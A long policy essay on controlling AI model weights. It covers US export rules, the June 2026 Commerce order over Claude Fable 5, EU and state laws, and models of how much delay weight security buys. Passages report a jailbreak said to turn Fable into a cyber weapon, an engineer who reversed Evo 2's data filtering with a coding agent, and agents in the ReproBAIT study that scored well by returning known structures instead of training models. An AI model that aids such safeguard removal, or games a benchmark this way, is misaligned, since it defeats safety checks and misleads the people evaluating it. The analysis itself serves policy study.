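Companies would have had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffery Kessler, the head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told enforcement officials not to enforce it.

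The May announcement did not repeal 4E091, because an agency can't repeal a regulation with a press release. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the rescission was only planned and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. Miller & Chevalier (2026) found the same in mid-2026, and 4E091 still appeared in the official online text on August 12. Many people nevertheless took the announcement as the end of the rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the announcement as having rescinded it, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office.

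The November rule on renting chips formally ended 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinds the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule and notes that BIS had never enforced them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that this removed 4E091, along with a related provision that extended the control to some weights produced abroad. The change took effect on November 19, when 4E091 had been in the regulations for 22 months.

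Closed weights therefore have no control number. Items that fall under US export law but aren't on the list go into a catch-all category called EAR99. Exporters can send these to most buyers without a licence, though not to embargoed countries, blacklisted companies or certain military users. An American developer could probably now sell the weights of its best model to a foreign company without asking the government, unless the Commerce Department told it otherwise. Leading developers have commercial reasons not to do this.

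### Why published weights fall outside export law

Even while 4E091 existed, it could not have stopped an American company from posting its weights online. US export rules exclude technology and software that someone has already "published", which broadly means made available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. A company would have needed a licence to send its weights privately to a customer in Paris, but not to publish them.

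Two decent reasons support excluding published weights from export controls. A licence can't keep information from foreigners once anyone can download it, and a government that licensed publication would be licensing something close to speech. But the exclusion puts the fewest limits on the kind of transfer that is hardest to reverse. The exemption in 4E091 also covered weights that a thief had published, though controlling their export would have had little practical effect once they were freely available.

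In July 2024, before the US government created 4E091, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, recommended against restricting open weights at that time. It thought there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out forever, so it advised the government to collect evidence, assess it regularly and be ready to act. Officials following that advice today would have more to assess, because at least one open-weight model can now build sophisticated software exploits, which none could do then.

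Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China, which limits what American export rules could do. Tech Policy Press reported in August 2026 that some administration officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation, and that an industry campaign opposed this. The article also calls a ban a terrible idea, but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce their risks. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

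### Does the First Amendment protect weights?

If Congress or Commerce tried to require licenses for publication, developers would probably challenge the requirement under the First Amendment. The closest precedents are about encryption. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming.

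Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment likely protects algorithms but not weights. The encryption cases give this distinction some support. A researcher who publishes an algorithm is explaining a method to people who can read it and learn from it. Nobody writes the weights, nobody can read a trillion of them, and most people who download them want to run the model.

The distinction isn't completely secure, though. Some researchers study weights to learn how a model works, and publishing a model is part of how they share their results. A court might also treat the model's answers as speech and worry about a rule that cuts the public off from them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. That seems prudent, because the protections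 would probably include published standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court, which would be useful even if judges later decided that weights aren't speech.

If Mark and Scher are right, a government could control the copying of weights more easily than the knowledge needed to rebuild a model. Requiring a licence to export closed weights would have a fairly good chance of surviving in court, but a ban on publishing better training methods would be much harder to defend.

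### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government's most forceful action on an AI model so far concerned access to the model. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic first launched Claude Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter. BIS uses such letters to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without first issuing a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has often used them for chip sales to particular customers in China.

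This order was far broader. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, wherever that person was. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

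The dispute was over a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Rozenshtein sets out both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the jailbreak could turn Fable into a working cyber weapon. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Neither side published enough for outsiders to judge how dangerous the jailbreak was.

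Lutnick relaxed the order in stages. On June 26 he let certain trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, and exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fortune (2026) reported that the partners were a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and that nothing had changed for Fable 5. The same day, another AI developer announced that it was limiting a new release to trusted partners at the government's request, though no order required it.

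On June 30 Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic had Fable 5 back online worldwide by July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

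### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick's order assumed that answering a foreigner's prompt can be an export. If the user is abroad, that depends on whether Anthropic has sent anything controlled out of the country. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. The June 30 letter lifted the requirements for both kinds of export, and Cyber Security News (2026) quotes it as covering any "deemed export or deemed reexport" of the two models.

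Handing over a model's weights, which Rozenshtein calls "the actual technology item itself", would clearly be a release of technology. Letting a foreign engineer at Anthropic read the weights is probably one too, although Rozenshtein warns that controlling such access could keep away the researchers needed to fix the model's problems. An ordinary user receives only an answer, not the weights, code or design.

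Much of the government's past practice goes against treating remote access as an export. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or source code. The opinions were still on the BIS website in June. In 2016 BIS also explained that potential access to technology isn't in itself a release. The pending Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would extend export law to remote access, which suggests that current law doesn't cover it.

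Commerce's best reply may be that access allows distillation. If a foreign company can ask a model enough questions to train a similar one, access gives it some of what the weights would. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing this to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. An expert can partly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. It would be strange to treat every chat with a model as an export because it might allow slow, imperfect copying, when the rules don't treat ordinary software that way.

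The government could more plausibly argue that some answers are themselves controlled technology. The control list already covers technology for developing "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences, but exempts reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. If a model taught a foreign user to build such software, that answer might well be an export. This could justify filtering some answers or requiring a licence for some users, but it is a poor basis for blocking a Canadian who wants help with a contract. The Harvard essay also notes that Commerce's letter targeted the models, not particular answers.

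Commerce itself relied on two other provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other covers military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person on these grounds. It also points out that Commerce didn't identify any controlled item that the models were needed to make or use.

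Anthropic could have argued that the exclusion for published material applied, which the Harvard essay considers plausible. That argument looks weak for the models themselves because, although anyone could buy access to Fable 5, Anthropic had never made the weights available to the public.

A court may never decide the question. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that Fable and its answers are informational materials, a category Congress has protected in sanctions law. Commerce lifted the order a week later, so the government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Legion could reply that Lutnick has threatened to bring the controls back.

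Using a hosted model is probably not an export under the current rules, although some of the model's answers might be. Anthropic still complied with the order within hours, and the models stayed offline for more than two weeks. A company given such an order is unlikely to risk penalties while it waits for a judge to rule.

The November chip rule may give Commerce a firmer way to limit access for some users abroad. Holland & Knight reports that a foreign data centre can need a licence when it rents computing power to a customer who then provides AI models to a Chinese company. Commerce has an export to regulate there because a physical chip has left the United States. The rule would not help Commerce limit access to a model running in the United States.

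### Who answers for a modified model

Lawmakers have chosen different points at which someone who modifies a published model becomes responsible for the result.

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier doesn't know that figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold. For the most powerful models, that is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The modifier's duties cover only what it changed.

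California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set a fixed threshold for when a fine-tuned model counted as new. A company that used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model would have become responsible for a new one. Below that threshold, the result would have counted as a derivative of the original, and the first developer would have kept important duties. Supporters of open weights opposed the bill partly because a developer might have had to answer for changes made by strangers.

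SB 53, the law that California passed instead, is more lenient. It counts the computing used for fine-tuning toward a model's total, but a company becomes a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or plans to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Someone who downloads a huge model and fine-tunes it with little computing therefore has no duties under the law.

All of these limits are far too high to cover the modifications that matter most for misuse. Even the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, an attempt to restore filtered biology knowledge, would have had to run roughly 600 times longer to reach the EU's one-third threshold, and removing refusals takes far less training than that. The EU rule is a reasonable way to decide which businesses should document and test their models, but it doesn't stop a person with a rented GPU from removing safeguards.

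A much lower limit would not fix this, because the people most likely to misuse a model wouldn't register.

### Duties that begin with training

The laws compared here require developers above a certain size to assess risks, publish plans and report incidents, but none of them forbids training a powerful model.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, its term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and protect it against cyberattack. The act exempts open-weight developers from some paperwork, unless their model is classed as posing systemic risk. DeepSeek V3.2 falls below the threshold, although it is more capable than GPT-4, which exceeded it. However, the European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

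California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is broadly similar. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have gone further by requiring some protections before training began, including a way to shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

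Under these thresholds, a developer that reaches a dangerous capability independently has the same duties as one that distilled it, provided both use enough computing. But distillation can reduce the computing needed, so a distiller is more likely to stay below the threshold. The EU's act partly corrects for this by counting computing spent on generating synthetic data. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed distillation more directly, covering any model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that would bring it closer to SB 53, which doesn't mention distillation.

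The laws also differ on theft. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, but they must report a theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. The New York version of June 2025 would have required a report if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm, which is more useful because officials could still warn likely victims before anyone was hurt. The EU's act lists model theft and accidental leaks among the dangers that developers of the most powerful models should guard against.

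Theft mainly falls under other laws. Prosecutors can use ordinary laws on hacking and trade secrets, as they did against Linwei Ding. American companies mostly rely on their terms of service to prevent distillation, while Congress considers sanctions.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | What it acts on | Status in early December 2026 | Theft | Distillation | Modified models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
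| 4E091 (US) | Closed weights | Never enforced; removed November 19 | No separate provision | Could add the teacher's training to the total | Exempt if based on open weights, up to a limit on extra training |
| June 2026 order (US) | Access to two Anthropic models, and their transfer | Lifted June 30 | No separate provision | Limited only by cutting off foreign users | No separate provision |
| AI Act (EU) | Training and modification | In force | Developers of the most powerful models must protect against it | Counts computing used to generate synthetic data | Modifier responsible above one-third of the original computing |
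| SB 53 (California) | Training | In force | Security plan required; report only after death or injury | Not mentioned | Modifier covered only if it uses more than 10²⁶ operations itself |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Training | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | June 2025 version required a report if it raised the risk of critical harm | June 2025 version covered it above $5 million | June 2025 version had no separate limit for fine-tuning |
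| SB 1047 (California) | Training and modification | Vetoed in 2024 | Would have required protection and reports | Not mentioned | Modifier responsible from 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million |

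## When does guarding weights buy time?

Securing a model's weights delays someone only until they can get the same capability another way. Perfect security may delay them a few weeks if another developer is about to publish an equivalent model, but it could delay them a year or more if nobody else is likely to publish or rebuild one soon.

### The first route to open

A small calculation with invented numbers gives a sense of scale. Suppose that only one closed model has a certain capability. In any month, a group that wants it has a 0.02 chance of getting the weights through theft, a 0.15 chance that another developer publishes an equivalent model, and a 0.03 chance of rebuilding the capability itself. The group takes whichever route opens first. The chances add up to 0.20 a month, so the average wait is:

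wait = 1 / (theft + publication + rebuilding) = 1 / 0.20 = 5 months

The table shows what happens if security ends theft, if publication stops, or if both happen. It also gives the chances that defenders get at least four months, which might be enough to fix a set of software flaws, and at least two years, which they might need for a vaccine.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Average wait | Chance of at least 4 months | Chance of at least 2 years |
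|---|---|---|---|
| All routes open | 5 months | 45% | Under 1% |
| Theft ended | 5.6 months | 49% | About 1% |
| Publication closed | 20 months | 82% | 30% |
| Both | 33 months | 89% | 49% |

Ending theft therefore gains about 17 days while publication is open and 13 months once it is closed. The 17 days is an average. With publication open, theft comes first in only one case in ten, and stopping it gains 5.6 months in that case and nothing in the other nine. With publication closed, theft comes first in four cases in ten, and stopping it gains 33 months each time.

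The calculation assumes that the chances stay constant, which is clearly wrong for rebuilding, since the cost falls every year. If the chance of rebuilding starts at 0.03 a month and doubles yearly, then with publication closed, ending theft raises the average wait from about 13 months to 16. That is a gain of about 3 months, compared with 13 under constant chances. The chance of publication isn't constant either, because open-weight models tend to follow closed ones after a typical lag, but this matters less. If an equivalent open-weight model were certain to appear after exactly six months, ending theft would raise the average wait from 5.2 months to 5.5.

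The calculation also treats the routes as independent. But a thief may publish the weights, letting everyone else download them, or may also steal training methods and use them to build their own models faster. Closing one route might also make people try harder at another, since a state that can no longer download good models has more reason to steal one.

### Why the answer differs for states and small groups

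A state with its own data centres is better than a criminal gang at stealing a model or rebuilding it, but once a model is published, both can download it on the same day. The next table uses another set of invented monthly probabilities.

| | State | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Theft / publication / rebuilding | 0.05 / 0.15 / 0.10 | 0.005 / 0.15 / 0.01 |
| Average wait, all routes open | 3.3 months | 6.1 months |
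| Theft ended | 4.0 months | 6.3 months |
| Publication closed | 6.7 months | 67 months |
| Both | 10 months | 100 months |

The 67 and 100 months are rough figures, and falling costs would let the group rebuild sooner. But the pattern seems right. Closing any one route gains little time against a state, because the others are nearly as quick. For a small group, publication matters far more than any other route, and guarding weights buys a lot of time only once publication is closed.

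A small group is most likely to obtain stolen weights from a more capable actor that steals them and passes them on. Keeping states out therefore also protects against groups that could never break in themselves.

### A general model that is costly to train and cheap to run

Stealing a model saves the most money when it costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build but can run on a few machines. The best recent example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected users in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

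Claude Mythos wasn't the only such model for long. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI found it about as good at hacking. AISI thinks this ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, any company near the frontier will probably develop it without trying to, and without anyone else's weights.

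GPT-5.5 was also a closed model, so criminals couldn't download its weights, but it gave thieves a second target. Once two companies hold weights with equivalent capabilities, a thief can attack whichever company guards them less well, so excellent security at one company protects the capability only as long as the other's security holds.

The open-weight GLM-5.3 could build similar exploits about five months after Mythos Preview appeared, so guarding Anthropic's weights could keep this ability from criminals for at most that long. If the chance of theft was 2% a month, as in the invented example, perfect security would have removed a roughly one-in-ten chance of theft over those five months. That reduction is worthwhile for a model that can break into companies, but it is a much smaller benefit than keeping the capability scarce indefinitely.

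Mythos Preview isn't a clean test of weight security, because Anthropic would have kept the weights private anyway. Anthropic also restricted the hosted service, which was unusual. As a result, attackers couldn't trick the model into helping them and imitators couldn't train on its answers, except for the unauthorised users who got in through a contractor.

The restriction also kept out some defenders. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that while the White House was still negotiating over access, the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing institute had it, but CISA, the agency that helps protect American infrastructure, did not. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, call Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing the model with defenders, important but insufficient. They worry about schools, hospitals, power grids and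 small public agencies, which often can't do much with a few months' warning.

Toner suggests that defenders can start earlier, without relying on secrecy, if developers and governments can forecast a dangerous ability before any model has it. A forecast six months ahead would have given defenders more time than the interval between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3.

### A narrow biological model that is cheap to train

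Biologists use AI models that learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. These models help design medicines, but some might also help an expert make a pathogen more dangerous. Most are far smaller than general-purpose models, so withholding the weights may add very little to a rival developer's costs.

In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on modern hardware. The public database of protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades of laboratory work. By these figures, the data cost up to 240,000 times as much as a training run might today. Skilled labour is also less of an obstacle than it used to be. Three graduate students at MIT built Boltz-1, an open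 model that matches the accuracy of AlphaFold 3, in four months.

AI agents may need even less time. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents the training data for three biological tools, 12 hours on a single GPU, and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing each tool. The agents had no internet access. The researchers then scored each agent's version of a tool on one main function, as a percentage of the original's score.

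| Tool | Best or typical result | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A closed-source tool for designing molecules | All four agents averaged 99% to 102% | $13 |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | Best attempt 112%; best by an open-weight model 98% | $19 |
| RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures | No clear reproduction | $31 |

An agent can score above 100% without building a better tool, because it was working toward that one measure and the original developers weren't. Some agents may also have memorized ProteinMPNN's public code during training. On the hardest tool, one agent scored well only by returning known structures instead of training a model to generate new ones.

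The result for the closed-source tool is the most relevant here. Its developers had withheld both the code and the weights, yet the agents matched its main function even when they had seen only the abstract. The task was easy, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues don't claim to have reproduced the whole tool. They also gave the agents the training data, which had cost so much in AlphaFold's case. The experiment shows that withholding code and weights offers little protection once someone has the training data.

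Developers of open-weight biological models have tried leaving dangerous data out of training. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Kamile Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no experience in biology, partly undid the exclusion in a weekend for about $760, using a coding agent that never refused. The altered model clearly improved on the viruses in its new training data, but its improvement on other human viruses wasn't statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues think the danger from this model is low because other public models already do better.

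Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found an even lower cost in a more controlled study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering worked well at first. As model size increased, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. The researchers then restored the lost ability by fine-tuning the filtered models on the missing proteins, which took no more than about $80 of computing, even for the largest model.

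Someone may not even need the missing data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025) found that excluded knowledge could persist inside a model and that common techniques could recover it, according to a summary in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* from CITP, a Princeton research centre.

In the earlier calculation, a narrow model with public training data has a very high chance of being rebuilt. If that chance is 0.5 a month and the chance of theft is 0.02, ending theft extends the average wait by about two days. But if controls on the data cut the chance of rebuilding to 0.02 as well, the average wait becomes 25 months, and ending theft doubles it to 50. Guarding the data therefore makes it worthwhile to guard the weights. A model trained on secret data also contains some of the information in them, so anyone who controls the data has to protect the weights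 too.

Righetti and colleagues favour controls on new datasets about viruses that could cause pandemics. Under one proposal they cite, researchers would need to have their identities accredited and their projects approved before using the most worrying data. Such a system can't withdraw data that is already public, and sharing data is common in this field. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found that 46% of the models it surveyed shared their training data, while 23% released their weights. Only 1.4% of the specialised biological models had any safeguards.

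Nobody knows how long data will remain the scarce input. Drug companies and governments are paying for large new datasets, some of which could be dangerous, and AI agents could assemble others from results scattered across published papers. It is also unclear whether a model needs secret data to acquire some harmful abilities. These are reasons to combine data controls with other measures, such as those Carter proposes in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* for deciding who may use a tool. Those measures would be less effective if people could cheaply rebuild the tool, unless the data were also hard to get.

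Someone with the right model still has to make the pathogen, but a lack of laboratory skill now looks less likely to stop most novices than people once hoped. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone. Materials are a better place to intervene, because advice from a chatbot can't replace a piece of DNA. A company that makes DNA to order can check the sequence and the customer, regardless of which model the customer used or how they got it.

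### A capability that takes a lot of computing to use

Some capabilities may need so much inference that a thief with the weights and a few chips can't use them properly. The thief then needs both weights and chips, and the slower of the two mostly decides the wait. If the monthly chance of getting the weights is a and the chance of getting enough chips is b, the average wait for both is:

wait = 1/a + 1/b − 1/(a + b)

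If a is 0.17 (0.02 for theft plus 0.15 for publication, as in the first example) and b is 0.02, the wait is about 51 months, and ending theft lengthens it by five days. This leaves out rebuilding, since anyone able to rebuild a large model already has chips. But a state that already has a large data centre lacks only the weights. Guarding a large model's weights therefore matters mainly against such states, which are the hardest attackers to keep out.

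AISI's tests in December 2026 suggest that hacking doesn't belong in this category, because a single attack doesn't need much computing even when an agent works for hours on one target. The institute built a small company network called Zero Energy with strong defences and no deliberate way in. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with $429 for the slightly older GPT-6 Astra.

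Those prices come from a large hosted service. As a crude comparison, the user who ran Kimi K3 on 16 older chips got 17 tokens a second for a single request. At that speed, 73.1 million tokens would take about 50 days. The real time would probably be shorter, because much of the text in such counts is text that agents reread, which a computer can process faster than new text. So a criminal gang with stolen weights and two machines could plausibly mount one serious attack in a few weeks.

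Attacking 1,000 networks would take the same 16 chips almost 16 years, even at the 147 tokens a second they produced in total when running many requests at once. Finishing in a month would take about 3,000 chips, although an experienced operator could do it with fewer. A thief could rent some of them, but that would again involve a supplier who might notice.

The Zero Energy results may overstate what an attacker could do to a real company. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, some standard Windows protections were off, and a setup error gave the models more access than intended. But AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, and better tools or a human helper could improve the models' results.

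AISI also lists safeguards and monitoring among the barriers between a test result and a real attack. A thief who runs the weights privately avoids both. The low running cost therefore makes Astra's weights more worth guarding, at least until an open-weight model can do the same.

Automated AI research probably fits this category better, since it takes many copies of the model and its experiments also need computing power. But AISI has found that agents can solve harder tasks when given more computing power, so a thief with fewer chips would probably still get a weaker version of the capability.

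### A capability that open models already have

Guarding a model's weights no longer delays access to a capability once anyone can download a model that matches it. On AISI's 32-step network, the open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5. For that kind of attack, someone who stole Opus 4.5 today would gain little over downloading GLM-5.2.

Anthropic still has reasons to protect the old weights, which might reveal its training methods or weaknesses in its newer models. Opus 4.5 may also be better than any open-weight model at another dangerous task, so a company needs to check each dangerous ability separately.

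Open-weight models don't yet match Astra's hacking ability, but Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects them to during 2027. Theft of Astra's weights could spread that ability several months sooner, so strong security is useful until then. It can't replace the preparations Haigh recommends, which include fixing flaws within hours instead of days and redoing any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier. Help Net Security reports that Haigh thinks the newest models could possibly, and perhaps probably, break into some British company networks on their own.

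### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, in a sense covers both copying and rebuilding. Article I forbids the five recognised nuclear powers from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone or helping other states make them. Article II forbids all other members from accepting such weapons or making their own. A treaty that covered only transfer would have done little to stop a country with its own uranium and engineers from building a weapon.

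Article III requires the non-nuclear members to accept inspections, which track nuclear material rather than knowledge. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracks uranium and plutonium because a bomb needs one or the other, and both are difficult to produce. It treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount someone could make a bomb from. The basic physics has been public for decades, but it is of little use without the material.

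Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck. This is too strong for frontier training, which depends on chips that only a few factories can make, but much closer to the truth for running a finished model or training a small biological one. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of Brookings Institution essays, Michael O'Hanlon replies to Chan that computers and biological laboratories also lack the large, distinctive sites that make arms control easier. For narrow biological models, the Biological Weapons Convention may be the better comparison. It bans the weapons, but its members have never agreed on how to verify compliance.

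These inspections would fail in Toner's thought experiment, in which a bomb needs less and less uranium. If the requirement fell tenfold each year, the 25 kilograms would shrink to 25 grams after three years, and inspectors would have to look for an amount small enough to fit in a pocket.

The comparison understates the damage from a leak. A thief who steals one set of weights can make any number of copies, whereas every bomb in Toner's imagined world still needs its own uranium. A single security failure can therefore matter much more for AI.

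The thought experiment may also make the long run look too bleak. Its uranium requirement falls on its own, whereas the cost of rebuilding an AI model falls partly because leading developers publish research and give followers a better model to learn from. Limiting what they publish and release could slow that fall, but would hurt everyone else who benefits from it. A would-be attacker may also need something that AI progress doesn't make easier to obtain, such as DNA from a company that screens its orders.

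Delay also helps defenders more in AI than in nuclear policy. If a country gets the bomb six months later, its neighbours are little better protected when it does. But in six months, the people responsible for software can fix many of its flaws, provided they know what threats to expect and have enough staff to act.

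## Should copying and rebuilding have separate rules?

People who agree on most of the facts about copying and rebuilding still recommend very different rules because they value delay differently. A control that delays a capability by six months is much more useful to someone who will spend those months fixing software than to someone who thinks the capability should never exist. Some would stop companies from training dangerous models, some would try to keep the models away from terrorists, and some think governments should mainly prepare for a world where anyone can have one.

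### Stopping dangerous models before anyone trains them

Researchers at MIRI think rules on weights come too late, because once a dangerous model exists, nobody can prove that every copy is gone. They want governments to be able to prevent its training. Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and judges how hard each would be to reverse. A state that refuses to admit inspectors can later let them in, but training a catastrophically dangerous model is almost impossible to undo. Eight of the other 14 developments can lead directly to such training. These eight include untracked chips, training runs spread over many small sites, and faster algorithms.

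On this view, waiting for clearer evidence is risky because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. Barnett therefore recommends steps that impose a fairly small burden now and keep a later halt possible. Governments would track chips, encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips, and require developers to report what their models can do. They might also station inspectors permanently at AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. People could keep using existing models.

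The main objection is that rival states wouldn't comply. A paper from the Hoover Institution argues that compliance is much harder to verify than it was for earlier technologies with military uses, that states will follow their own interests, and that AI's benefits make lasting restraint unpopular. The paper recommends strengthening resilience and shaping AI development instead of trying to stop it.

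Barnett accepts that today's leaders would probably refuse intrusive inspections, but thinks they might agree if they came to believe the alternative was a race to catastrophe. The same monitoring would also help a government that only wanted to slow development or require certain safety methods, so it is worth building even if a ban never comes. The case for the ban itself is weaker because it depends on leaders becoming worried enough in time. Prevention is already too late for some kinds of hacking, since anyone can download GLM-5.3.

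### Keeping chips, weights and services from rogue actors

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also doubt that a moratorium would hold, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was head of the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper. They would treat superpowers differently from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states.

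Superpowers would restrain each other by threatening sabotage. A state that saw a rival getting close to AI-based dominance could corrupt the rival's training run, attack the data centre's cooling system or, in the worst case, bomb the building. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Rogue actors are less predictable, so the plan is to deny them what they need. Sellers of advanced chips would need a licence, officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and chips could lock if someone moved them to a forbidden country. Developers would guard their weights. Companies that host models would filter dangerous requests and check customers' identities, so that a known virologist could get help that an anonymous customer couldn't.

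The case for combining these controls is that each makes up for weaknesses in the others. A group that steals the weights still needs chips to run them, and a group without the weights has to use a service that can refuse it. Rival countries have cooperated on similar controls before. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure uranium and chemical weapons because neither country wanted terrorists to get them.

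Unlike the people working on SL5, Hendrycks and colleagues don't want weight security strong enough to keep out a superpower. They point out that at most American AI companies a double-digit percentage of researchers are Chinese nationals. Removing them would drive that talent abroad, and moving everyone else to an isolated site would slow the work. They also think such tight security would raise the risk of escalation, presumably because a state that can't see into a rival's project may assume the worst. They worry more about published weights, since terrorists are far more likely than a superpower to use a bioweapon, so they propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

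Toner objects that this plan targets a fixed level of capability. She says that something that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that training compute and benchmark performance are more than 95% correlated, but this doesn't answer the objection, because the compute needed for any given score still falls over time.

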